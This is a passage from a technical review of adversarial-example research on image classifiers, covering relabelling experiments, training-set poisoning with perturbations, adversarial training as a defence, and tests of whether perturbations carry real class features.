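| Ordinarily trained | 43.7% | 16.2% | 40.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% | 28.7% |

With the ordinary source classifier, the new network predicted the next class about three times as often as the average remaining wrong class (16.2% against 5.0%). The wrong labels clearly influenced it, but the perturbations influenced it more. With the adversarially trained source, the visible content had much more influence than the perturbations, even though the relabelling was the same.

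These figures also suggest that the direct influence of the wrong labels explains only part of the gap between the two relabellings. If the network trained on the random relabelling had spread its errors evenly, each wrong class would have received 4.1% of its answers. Deterministic relabelling would then have added about 12 points to the next class and 7.5 points to the other wrong classes combined. This division is rough because real errors are not spread evenly, but a good part of the accuracy seems to have been lost because the network learned the perturbation patterns less well, not because it applied the frog-to-horse rule.

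### Three datasets and three norms

Kumano and colleagues extended the comparison to L0 and L∞ perturbations and to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They used a six-layer convolutional network for these two datasets. For CIFAR-10 they used WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual number of filters per layer. They again used the next class as the deterministic target.

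The L2 and L∞ perturbations came from 100 steps of projected gradient descent. For L0, each step added the pixel with the largest gradient to a set and then adjusted every pixel in the set. The number of steps therefore limited how many pixels could change, but each of those pixels could change by any amount.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Random relabelling | Deterministic relabelling | Gap (points) |
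|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0, 10 pixels | 28.4% | 0.71% | 27.7 |
| MNIST | L2, 2.0 | 92.9% | 38.4% | 54.5 |
| MNIST | L∞, 0.3 | 89.1% | 10.3% | 78.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0, 35 pixels | 10.5% | 1.31% | 9.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L2, 2.0 | 54.8% | 25.1% | 29.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞, 0.3 | 61.4% | 22.9% | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0, 150 pixels | 54.9% | 16.8% | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 34.3 |
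| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.1 | 77.2% | 51.5% | 25.7 |

Deterministic relabelling gave lower accuracy than random relabelling in all nine comparisons. Under random relabelling, eight of the nine scores were well above the 10% expected from guessing. A network trained on images with only ten of 784 pixels altered classified 28.4% of clean MNIST digits correctly.

The exception is Fashion-MNIST with L0 perturbations, at 10.5%. Kumano and colleagues suggest that changing a few pixels may not be enough to override the features of clothes, which cover much of the image. The classifier did learn something under the same pixel limit when the perturbations were added to random noise, which fits that explanation.

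On MNIST, L0 perturbations under deterministic relabelling gave an accuracy of 0.71%. A network that had learned nothing would get about 10%, so this one must have systematically avoided the true class. It had almost certainly learned to read the visible digit and answer with the next one. The result under random relabelling shows that a network could learn from these ten-pixel perturbations, but they had almost no influence once the visible digit also predicted the label.

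Guessing is therefore a poor baseline for deterministic relabelling. A network that learns only the visible content would score close to 0%, and any influence from the perturbations would raise that score. The 10.3% for L∞ perturbations on MNIST is hard to interpret because it could come from a network that guessed or from one that followed the perturbation patterns on a tenth of the test digits and the visible content on the rest. Counting the next-class answers, as Ilyas and colleagues did, would distinguish these cases.

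### Other influences on the gap

The gap is not a clean measure of the mislabelled content's influence, because the training settings often differed between the two relabellings too. For random relabelling on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.01 and augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as flips). For deterministic relabelling, they used a learning rate of 0.1 and no augmentation. On Restricted ImageNet, the rates were 0.01 and 0.05 respectively. They chose these settings by searching over several, so each network may have been close to its best performance, but part of the gap could still come from the settings.

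Kumano and colleagues used the same initial learning rate for random and deterministic relabelling in eight of their nine comparisons. The exception was L∞ on CIFAR-10, where they used 0.01 for random and 0.1 for deterministic. That comparison also has the smallest gap of the three on CIFAR-10, but the different learning rates make it risky to conclude that L∞ perturbations compete with visible content better than the other kinds do.

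Results on CIFAR-10 show how much the gap can vary between laboratories. Both teams used an L2 limit of 0.5 and 100 steps of length 0.1, but their networks and training settings differed. Also, only Ilyas and colleagues allowed a random target to be the original class. Crawford and colleagues later repeated the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

| Experiment on CIFAR-10 | Random | Deterministic | Gap (points) |
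|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% | 19.6 |
| Kumano and colleagues, L2 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 34.3 |
| Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% | 28.6 |

The first two experiments have similar results for deterministic relabelling, but their gaps differ by almost 15 points because their results for random relabelling differ. It would be a poor explanation to say that the visible frogs had more influence in one experiment than in the other.

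Attack strength also affects accuracy, but stronger attacks do not always raise it. On MNIST, an L∞ limit of 0.3 allows a perturbation an L2 length of up to 8.4, about four times the L2 limit of 2.0. Yet under deterministic relabelling, the L∞ perturbations gave an accuracy of only 10.3%, against 38.4% for the L2 perturbations. The patterns in a perturbation seem to matter at least as much as its length. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* varied perturbation size within one norm, using random relabelling on medical images. Doubling the L∞ limit from 4/255 to 8/255 raised accuracy slightly on some datasets and lowered it by more on others.

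Ilyas and colleagues also altered pictures with no fixed limit on the size of the change. They started from one training picture and altered it for 1,000 steps, until the activity in the source network's last hidden layer resembled its activity for a second, unrelated picture. They then gave the altered picture the second one's label. The altered pictures still looked more like the starting pictures, so most labels seemed wrong, but a network trained on them reached 87.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Crawford and colleagues got 81.5% with the same method. The fair comparison is with the 63.3% from random relabelling, because the starting picture is unrelated to the label here. The higher accuracy may come from the lack of a size limit, or from copying the network's full response to a real photograph instead of raising the score of a single label.

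The dataset also affects the gap, partly because accuracy can't fall by more than its starting value. The gap for L0 perturbations on Fashion-MNIST is only 9.2 points because accuracy under random relabelling was just 10.5%. The 1.31% accuracy under deterministic relabelling still suggests that the visible content dominated almost completely.

Dividing the deterministic score by the random one avoids this problem, but not the others. For L2 perturbations the ratio is 0.41 on MNIST, 0.46 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.56 on CIFAR-10, and the order is the same for L0 and L∞. A plausible reason is that digits are easy to recognise, so a network quickly learns to pair each visible digit with its wrong label, while photographs take longer. However, the CIFAR-10 experiments also used a different network and different perturbation limits. The comparison between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is better controlled,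 since the network, the learning rate and the L2 and L∞ limits were the same.

Finally, the two relabellings produce different perturbations. Deterministic relabelling applies perturbations toward "horse" only to pictures of frogs, while random relabelling applies them to pictures of every class. With random relabelling, the network is therefore trained on the pattern in more varied surroundings and may learn a version of it that works better on new pictures. This could widen the gap even if the network learned nothing from the visible content.

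### Deterministic relabelling as a stricter test

An accuracy above chance under deterministic relabelling is strong evidence by itself, even if the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The results with perturbations computed from the adversarially trained source classifier show why. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, random relabelling still gave 25.2% with these perturbations, while deterministic relabelling gave 5.8%.

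Under random relabelling, a weak signal can produce a respectable score because no other signal predicts the labels. The weak signal might even be a faint visible trace of the target class, a possibility that researchers have examined separately. Under deterministic relabelling, an image with a faint trace of a horse would also contain a clearly visible frog that predicts the same label, and the score of 5.8% suggests that the classifier learns the stronger signal.

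The 43.7% result with the ordinary source classifier therefore supports a stronger conclusion than the 63.3% result. It shows that a network learns useful patterns from perturbations even when it could fit every training label using the visible content alone. This setup is closer to ordinary training, where a photograph of a frog contains both a visible frog and fainter patterns, and both predict "frog". Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary training can pick up non-robust features even when robust ones are available.

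This result does not establish how much an ordinary classifier depends on such features. The attack raises the target's score as far as the limit allows, so the patterns may be much stronger in a perturbed picture than in a natural one. A network may learn them from the relabelled set and still use them less in ordinary training. If the patterns are weaker in clean photographs, a network that has learned them well will also sometimes miss them in the test data, and its test accuracy will understate what it learned. Crawford and colleagues similarly do not expect perfect accuracy, because the training and test pictures differ and the perturbations may use only some of the features that predict a class.

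### Other architectures and medical images

A network can learn from the perturbations even if its architecture differs from the source classifier's. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the deterministic set computed from a ResNet-50. The architectures that then scored higher on clean images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled more often after ordinary training. This fits the idea that those architectures tend to learn the same patterns as the ResNet-50.

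In 2026, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extended random relabelling to five medical datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT slices. The images were 32 × 32 pixels, and both the source classifier and the new one were 16-layer WideResNets. The study used only training images that the source classifier labelled correctly, and it perturbed them with 100 steps of projected gradient descent at an L∞ limit of 4/255.

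The new networks scored well above chance on all five datasets in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes don't dominate. Balanced accuracy was 59.24% on the tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for a network trained on clean pictures with correct labels. It was 81.62% on the chest X-rays, but guessing gives 50% there because there are only two classes. The study describes the visible content as uncorrelated with the new labels. With two classes, that would mean about half the X-rays kept their correct label.

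On test pictures with added noise, blur or changed contrast, these networks' accuracy fell to slightly above chance on every dataset except the chest X-rays. The accuracy of networks trained on clean pictures also fell a lot, from 88.55% to 24.89% on the tissue slides. The study attributes both declines to non-robust features. The relabelled CIFAR-10 networks lost comparatively little accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, but that test set contains new photographs, not deliberately degraded ones.

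The medical study didn't include deterministic relabelling, so it shows that the perturbations contain useful patterns but not whether a network would learn them when it could learn from the visible anatomy instead. The study predicts similar results for higher resolutions, three-dimensional scans and vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another, but it tested none of these. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published replication of the relabelling experiments on transformers or on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The evidence so far comes from convolutional networks, mostly trained on very small pictures.

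## Experiments with original labels on perturbed images

The remaining training condition reverses perturbation learning by keeping each picture's original label, so a frog perturbed toward "horse" is still labelled "frog". A network trained only on such pictures can do worse than random guessing on clean photographs, even though a person checking the training set would find nothing wrong with it.

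### Accuracy below guessing

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, perturbed every training picture in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using source classifiers trained on clean data. They compared untargeted perturbations, which only raised the loss on the correct label, with targeted ones, which moved each picture toward the class three places after its own in the list. Cats, for example, moved toward "frog" and frogs toward "truck". They then trained 18-layer networks from scratch on the perturbed pictures with their original labels.

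| Perturbations in the training set | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | ImageNet, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted, L∞ limit 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Targeted, L∞ limit 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Untargeted, L∞ limit 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Targeted, L∞ limit 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

At the larger perturbation limit, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below the 10% expected from guessing. Four other architectures scored between 6% and 11%. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, so the size of the perturbations can't explain the drop.

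The networks fit the perturbed data easily. An 18-layer network reached 99.99% accuracy on the perturbed CIFAR-10 training images but only 6.16% on the clean versions of those images.

On ImageNet, targeted perturbations did far more harm than untargeted ones. Fowl and colleagues found that an untargeted attack can push images from many classes toward the same few classes, and they suggest that a network ignores the resulting patterns because they don't help distinguish the labels. A targeted attack gives each class its own pattern. Untargeted results also varied between perturbed datasets. The published untargeted figures come from one of the more damaging sets, so the typical gap may be wider than the table shows.

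### Two conflicting cues in a clean photograph

In the targeted CIFAR-10 set, visible frogs always have the label "frog", but the perturbation toward "frog" appears only on pictures of cats, which have the label "cat". If the feature hypothesis is right, a clean frog photograph contains something like that perturbation, so the visible frog points the network to "frog" while the faint pattern points it to "cat".

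The new network usually learned from the faint perturbation rather than the visible object. When the source classifier had moved dogs toward "cat", for example, the new network labelled clean cats "dog". Its confusions on clean test pictures closely matched the class pairs in the attack. These mistakes are better evidence for the feature hypothesis than the low accuracy is, because a network that had simply failed to learn would not be expected to make them. Consistent with this, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when Fowl and colleagues replaced the original labels on the untargeted set with the source classifier's predictions.

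The source classifier matters here too. Perturbations computed from an adversarially trained one left accuracy at 81.79%.

A modest number of clean images removes most of the damage. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set clean and 90% perturbed, accuracy was 85.34%, slightly above the 82.30% from training on the clean 10% alone. With half the set clean, accuracy was 92.20%, compared with 92.48% from training on the clean half alone. A plausible reason is that the visible animal becomes the more reliable cue, because a visible frog is always labelled "frog", while the faint frog pattern appears with the label "frog" on clean frog images and with another label on perturbed images.

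Perturbing all the training pictures of a class can sharply reduce accuracy on that class even when the pictures of other classes are clean. In a face-recognition experiment, Fowl and colleagues perturbed all the training pictures of 50 people and left those of 10,525 others clean. Accuracy on the 50 people fell from 86% to 8%.

### How many weak features can outweigh a strong one

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *delusive* for attacks that slightly perturb correctly labelled training data to raise the error on clean test data. Its simplified model shows how a tiny change can override an obvious feature.

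In the model there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a picture consists of d + 1 numbers. The first number averages 1 in the +1 class and −1 in the other, so it is a strong feature. Each of the other d numbers averages only η or −η, where η is small. Every number also has independent random noise with standard deviation σ. The best classifier for clean data weights each number by its average and takes the sign of

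x₀ + η(x₁ + … + x_d).

Now let the attacker move each weak feature by 2η, which turns its average from η to −η in the +1 class and from −η to η in the −1 class. The labels stay correct and the strong feature is unchanged. The best classifier for this perturbed data takes the sign of

x₀ − η(x₁ + … + x_d).

On clean pictures from the +1 class, that sum averages 1 − dη². The strong feature contributes the 1 and the weak features contribute −dη², so the weak features win once d is greater than 1/η². The classifier's accuracy on clean data is

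Φ( (1 − dη²) / (σ√(1 + dη²)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the two influences balance at 10,000 weak features and accuracy is 50%. At 30,000 it is 16%, although the strong feature alone would give 84% and the best classifier for clean data 98%. The attacker has moved each weak feature by only 0.02, while the two classes' averages on the strong feature are 2 apart.

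The attacker can also strengthen the weak features, from η to 3η. The classifier then relies on them too heavily and makes more mistakes on clean images, where they are weaker. Tao and colleagues prove that this always does less harm than reversing the features.

### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training can recover much of the lost accuracy. Suppose that the attacker moves a frog picture x to x′, at most ε away, and keeps the label "frog". The original x then lies within ε of x′. A classifier that answers "frog" everywhere within ε of x′ must therefore also answer "frog" on x. The same reasoning applies to the loss: the loss on x can't exceed the highest loss within ε of x′. Averaged over all pictures, this gives the main theorem of Tao and colleagues:

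expected loss on clean data ≤ expected worst-case loss on perturbed data.

Adversarial training tries to minimise the right-hand side. The inequality holds for any classifier and any data distribution, provided the limit used in adversarial training is at least as large as the attacker's. It guarantees little if the worst-case loss stays high, and a classifier with a low worst-case loss on its training pictures may not have one on new pictures.

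In the simplified model, the effect of adversarial training with a limit of 2η depends on how the attacker changed the weak features. If the attacker reversed them, the best linear classifier ignores them, and its accuracy is 84% however many there are. If the attacker strengthened them to 3η, the classifier still uses them but no longer relies on them too heavily, and its accuracy rises with their number.

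Tao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, an L∞ limit of 8/255 and six kinds of perturbation. All the training images kept their original labels.

| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Toward a fixed wrong class, computed for each picture | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| Toward the correct class, computed for each picture | 61.35% | 86.74% |
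| Toward a fixed wrong class, one pattern per class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| Toward the correct class, one pattern per class | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| Random, one pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |
| From a generator trained to cause errors | 15.76% | 82.84% |

With adversarial training, accuracy on every perturbed set was within 2.4 points of accuracy on the clean set. Most of the remaining loss comes from adversarial training itself, which lowers accuracy by about nine points even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues got a similar result for their targeted perturbations, with 83.01% accuracy after adversarial training. Adding random noise to the pictures during training barely helped against perturbations toward a wrong class, raising accuracy from 15.70% to 17.32% when each picture had its own perturbation.

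The random patterns have no connection to any natural class, yet they reduced accuracy in this condition to about the level of guessing. A network can apparently use any simple, consistent mark as a shortcut to the label and learn little about the visible object. Low accuracy therefore doesn't show that a perturbation contains class features. The systematic confusions that Fowl and colleagues found do support the presence of class features, because there is no reason a random mark would make a network label clean cats "dog".

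In practice, the defender's limit can be smaller than the theorem requires. Against perturbations with an L2 limit of 0.5, the best limit for adversarial training was about 0.25 for perturbations computed separately for each picture, 0.4 for computed patterns shared by a class and 0.1 for random patterns. Larger limits lowered accuracy slightly.

Adversarial training is less successful against some newer perturbations. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training on its perturbed data, 21.5 points lower than after training on the original images. Adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, which probably explains part of that gap.

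### Pretraining and image compression

These experiments mostly start from networks with random weights. Many classifiers used in practice start from a network already trained on another large dataset, and this can change which cue the classifier relies on. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested six existing kinds of perturbation designed to make correctly labelled data useless for training, but not those of Fowl and colleagues.

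An 18-layer network trained from scratch on the six perturbed versions of CIFAR-10 reached between 10.67% and 41.34% accuracy. The same architecture pretrained on ImageNet reached between 23.17% and 82.72%. The pretrained network reached 84.10% with clean CIFAR-10 data, so one of the six perturbations had almost no effect on it. Accuracy steadily fell as Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. A pretrained network already has features for visible objects, which presumably makes it easier to connect them to the new labels before the network comes to rely on the perturbation.

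Li and colleagues then designed perturbations that a pretrained network would associate with a wrong class regardless of what the image showed. Under these perturbations, accuracy was 14.40% with pretraining and 10.18% without. Pretraining therefore makes a network rely more on visible content, but perturbations designed with pretraining in mind can counteract this effect.

JPEG compression can also weaken a perturbation. For one of the six older kinds, saving the training images at quality 90 raised the pretrained network's accuracy from 23.17% to 60.94%. The new perturbations remained effective under much stronger compression. Accuracy stayed near 20% at quality 30 and rose to 68.08% only at quality 10, where compression visibly damages the image.

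Other changes to the training images have had less consistent effects. Fowl and colleagues tried blurring the images, cutting out patches and mixing pairs, and accuracy stayed below 16% in every case. Li and colleagues tried similar changes with their pretrained network on five of the six older perturbations. Cutting out patches lowered accuracy for four of the five and raised it from 23.17% to 29.31% for the other. Blending pairs of images raised accuracy for four of the five.

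### Label noise from adversarial training

Adversarial training also pairs perturbed images with their original labels, though it recomputes the perturbations as the network changes. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that keeping these labels makes some of them wrong for the perturbed images, even if they were all right for the originals.

Dong and colleagues treat the true label as probabilistic and define label noise as the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one. Suppose a group of nearly identical pictures are frogs with probability 1, and perturbing them lowers this probability to 0.9. About 10% of the perturbed pictures should then have another label, but adversarial training still labels them all "frog", so this set has about 10% label noise. A slight shift in the probabilities is enough to cause this noise,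 even if no picture looks more like a horse than a frog, because the shift affects every picture in the set.

They first prove a lower bound on the noise for perturbations computed from an ideal classifier, one that returns the true label probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong labels is at least

(ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − √(log(2/δ)/(2N)).

Here q is the average probability of the assigned label before the perturbation, and N is the number of training pictures. L limits how fast the label probability can change as the picture changes, and σₘ and σ_M limit its curvature. The first term grows with the perturbation size and shrinks as the original labels become more certain. Because this term vanishes when q = 1 and the other two can outweigh it, the bound is more useful for showing what the noise depends on than for estimating how much there is. For a real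 source classifier, Dong and colleagues add further error terms because its probabilities only approximate the true ones.

Their explanation links this noise to *robust overfitting*. During adversarial training, accuracy under attack on new pictures often rises and then falls while the network keeps improving on its training data. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows this fall even when none of the original labels were corrupted. If Dong and colleagues are right, the network is still fitting wrong labels, much as ordinary networks do when they memorise label noise late in training.

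One experiment isolates the effect of the perturbations. The researchers perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures once, using an adversarially trained source classifier, kept the original labels, and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. At a perturbation size of 16/255, test error fell and then rose clearly. Training on clean pictures, or on pictures with Gaussian noise as large as 80/255, produced no such rise. This suggests that the overfitting came from the adversarial nature of the changes rather than from changing the pictures at all, as the label-noise explanation predicts.

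Two further observations fit this explanation. Robust overfitting is weaker when the perturbations are smaller or the labels of the training images are more certain, as the bound suggests. When Dong and colleagues continued adversarial training of a large network beyond 1,000 passes through the data, its error under attack eventually fell again. In ordinary training, this second fall, called double descent, occurs mainly when the training labels are very noisy.

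They also tried to remove the noise by changing the labels. They gave each perturbed picture a mixture of its original label (for example, "frog" with certainty) and the probabilities from an earlier adversarially trained classifier. The table gives accuracy under attack at the best point in training and at the end.

| Dataset | Original labels, best → last | Adjusted labels, best → last |
|---|---|---|
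| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% → 41.42% | 49.05% → 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% → 19.75% | 26.36% → 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% → 15.40% | 18.29% → 18.39% |

The late fall almost disappeared on all three datasets. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since less certain labels may also discourage overfitting for other reasons. A deeper difficulty is that perturbed pictures don't occur naturally, so nobody can observe how often each label would be right for them. Dong and colleagues have to estimate those probabilities from a classifier.

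### Adversarial training on data with wrong labels

Although adversarial training may create label noise, it also makes networks less likely to memorise wrong labels already in the data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, randomly changed 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. With ordinary training, the networks again memorised the wrong labels, and their accuracy on clean test pictures fell. With adversarial training, they fitted far fewer of the wrong labels, and their accuracy fell much less or not at all. On MNIST, adversarially trained networks did almost as well with wrong labels as without them.

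Zhu and colleagues attribute this to smoothing. Adversarial training trains the network to predict "frog" throughout the neighbourhood of each correctly labelled frog. If most labels are correct, these neighbourhoods crowd out the small "horse" region that an ordinary network forms around a mislabelled frog. The network either fails to learn the wrong label or learns it so weakly that a very short attack changes its prediction.

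The number of attack steps needed to change the classifier's answer can help identify wrong labels. In the experiments, correctly labelled pictures usually took more steps than mislabelled ones. Step counts separated the two groups even when 40% of the labels had been moved to a neighbouring class, where the loss values for right and wrong labels overlapped heavily. Unusual pictures with correct labels also get low step counts, so a low count is only a sign of a possible error.

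Zou, Frei and Gu (2021) proved in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* that adversarial training can produce a robust linear classifier from noisy data. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* reports a limit to this noise tolerance in deep networks, where one standard form of adversarial training failed to converge on CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise.

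The results of Zhu and Dong are compatible because they concern different kinds of noise. Zhu and colleagues' wrong labels fall on separate pictures surrounded by correctly labelled ones, which can outweigh them. According to Dong and colleagues, the label on every perturbed picture is slightly too certain, so there are no unaffected neighbours to correct it. This may also help explain why Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *NoiLin*, recommend considering deliberate label noise in adversarial training. If the original labels are too certain for the perturbed pictures, occasionally changing them could bring them closer to the true probabilities.

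### The same pictures with renamed labels

Suppose the targets are fixed and the source classifier moves each class toward the next one, so dogs move toward "frog" and frogs toward "horse". Keeping the original labels or replacing them with the target labels gives two training sets with the same pictures. Renaming every "dog" label "frog", every "frog" label "horse" and so on turns the first set into the second. Cross-entropy treats all label names alike, so training on either set with the same settings should produce the same classifier, apart from random variation and the names of its outputs, even though the accuracies differ.

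| Cue in a clean frog photograph | Answer learned from original labels | Answer learned after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Visible frog | "frog" | "horse" |
| Faint pattern toward "frog" | "dog" | "frog" |

A correct answer therefore suggests that the network followed the visible content if it was trained on the original labels, and the perturbation if it was trained on the new ones. In the deterministic experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, which used new labels, the network assigned 43.7% of test images to the correct class and 16.2% to the next class. If the training images had kept their original labels, each answer would have moved back one class, so 16.2% would have been correct and 43.7% would have gone to the preceding class. Tao and colleagues measured 15.70% accuracy with original labels and fixed wrong-class targets, though they used a different norm and network.

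With fixed targets, a fall from 95% to 16% and a rise from 10% to 44% can come from the same network, so counting them as two separate demonstrations of the perturbations' influence would be a mistake. Experiments with original labels still add evidence when they change something else, such as the source classifier, the starting network or the share of clean images.

This equivalence does not hold for random targets. If every picture kept its original label but was perturbed toward a randomly chosen class, the perturbation would carry almost no information about the label, while the visible animal would predict it perfectly. A network should then rely mainly on the animal and lose much less accuracy. The closest evidence is the untargeted ImageNet experiment, where the perturbations predicted the labels poorly and accuracy at the larger limit was 36.63%, compared with 1.45% for fixed targets.

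## Tests of whether the perturbations carry real class features

According to the feature hypothesis, perturbation learning succeeds because the perturbations contain patterns that occur naturally in the target class. But the perturbations might instead contain a faint version of something visible, or information about the source classifier that has little to do with what members of that class look like.

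Several of these alternatives date from August 2019, when the online journal Distill published comments on Ilyas and colleagues' paper, along with their response. Many of the comments included new experiments.

### Faint traces of visible features

A perturbation toward "horse" might make a frog picture very slightly more horse-like in ways a person would notice if the change were larger. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of how this could mislead. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because no permitted perturbation can change its sign.

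If the label "cat" is +1 and "dog" is −1, the product of feature and label averages 0 under random relabelling before the attack. The attack moves each picture's feature by 0.1 toward its target label, which raises the average to 0.1. This signal is weak, but the feature is ten times as strong in clean pictures, so a classifier that learns it could do well on the test data. Under deterministic relabelling, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". The average is then −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it, and a classifier that used the feature would get clean pictures wrong.

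In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier, one for each class. Because each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, he could prove that at least 80% of test pictures keep the same prediction anywhere within an L2 distance of 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only those ten features. It scored 23.5% on clean pictures after random relabelling and 6.81% after deterministic relabelling.

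Leaked robust features can therefore explain some of the success of random relabelling. Goh compares the 23.5% accuracy he obtained from these features with a total of 88%, but the 88% seems to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% on CIFAR-10, so leakage accounts for at least a quarter of the accuracy above random guessing. Goh calls his estimate a weak lower bound because a nonlinear classifier might extract more from robust features.

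Under deterministic relabelling, the robust features lowered accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. Ilyas and colleagues got 25.2% and 5.8% with an adversarially trained source classifier, close to Goh's results, which makes sense if perturbations from such a source contain mostly robust features. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 43.7% from the ordinary source. Engstrom and colleagues reply that possible leakage was one of their main reasons for building the deterministic set.

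In a separate comment, Goh pointed out a weakness in how non-robust features are defined. A feature could be the sum of two parts, one that predicts the class but resists the attack and one that predicts nothing but is easy to change. The sum would count as useful and non-robust, although the attack never changes the useful part. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but such features could not produce their 43.7% accuracy, which requires patterns that predict the class and that the attack can change. In a frog picture relabelled "horse", the predictive part would still indicate a frog, so the network would learn to call clean frogs "horse".

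### Perturbations that fool only one classifier

Engstrom and colleagues describe two possible worlds, one in which adversarial perturbations exploit flaws unrelated to the classes, and one in which they change patterns that help classify clean pictures. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that both kinds of perturbation exist for the same classifier.

He trained a source classifier f and ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ with the same architecture but different starting values. For a picture with original label y and target label t, he then looked for a perturbed picture x′ that minimises

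L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y).

The first term is small if the source classifier classifies the image as "horse", and the second is small if the other ten still classify it as "frog". Nakkiran compared these perturbations with those from ordinary projected gradient descent, at limits of 8/255 in L∞ and 2.5 in L2. He also trained new networks on images with each kind of perturbation, using deterministic relabelling.

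| Perturbation | Fools the source | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after relabelling | Next-class answers after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the source classifier almost every time, but new networks trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from the perturbations. They learned from the visible content instead, so networks trained on perturbed frogs labelled "horse" also labelled clean frogs "horse".

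His method could have lowered accuracy in another way. The second term favours perturbations that make the picture more frog-like to the ten other networks, so the new network might have seen extra frog patterns labelled "horse" and learned a wrong rule. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random relabelling, where extra frog patterns would appear with every label and the network could not learn to link them to any particular wrong class. Accuracy was still only 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations. With deterministic relabelling it was 7.8%, compared with 33.4%. The simplest explanation is that these perturbations contain almost no patterns of the target class.

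Engstrom and colleagues respond that they never claimed all adversarial perturbations use class features. They say Nakkiran's result strengthens their case, because perturbations that don't fool other networks also turned out to be useless for training. They also argue that if ordinary attacks merely leaked a few useful patterns into otherwise meaningless perturbations, a new network would still rely mainly on the visible content, whereas theirs predicted the true class far more often than the next one. That argument doesn't extend to all ordinary attacks, because the network trained on Nakkiran's ordinary L∞ attack predicted the next class more often than the true one. Its accuracy of 23.7% is still far above the near-zero score of a network that uses only the visible content.

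Nakkiran also built a problem in which every adversarial perturbation seems to be a flaw of the classifier. The pictures are all black or all white, coded as −1 and +1, with pixel noise of up to 0.1 and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. An adversarial change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost all test pictures. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels, much as the networks of Sanyal and colleagues did.

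### How many perturbations use shared patterns

Nakkiran designed his perturbations to be useless to other networks, so his experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary attack produces similar ones. Crawford and colleagues estimated that frequency in 2026. They call a perturbation that doesn't use class features an *adversarial bug* and identify bugs by checking whether the perturbation also affects other networks.

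For each source classifier, they trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting values, then averaged the four networks' probabilities. Their score is

(distance between the average outputs for the clean and perturbed picture) / (typical distance between the outputs for clean pictures of the two classes).

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score of 1 means the perturbation changes the four networks' predictions as much as replacing the frog photograph with a real photograph of a horse, and a score near 0 means the predictions hardly change. Suppose the networks typically assign frogs 90% for "frog" and 10% for "horse", and the reverse for horses. If a perturbation changes their prediction on a frog to 80% and 20%, its score is about 0.16.

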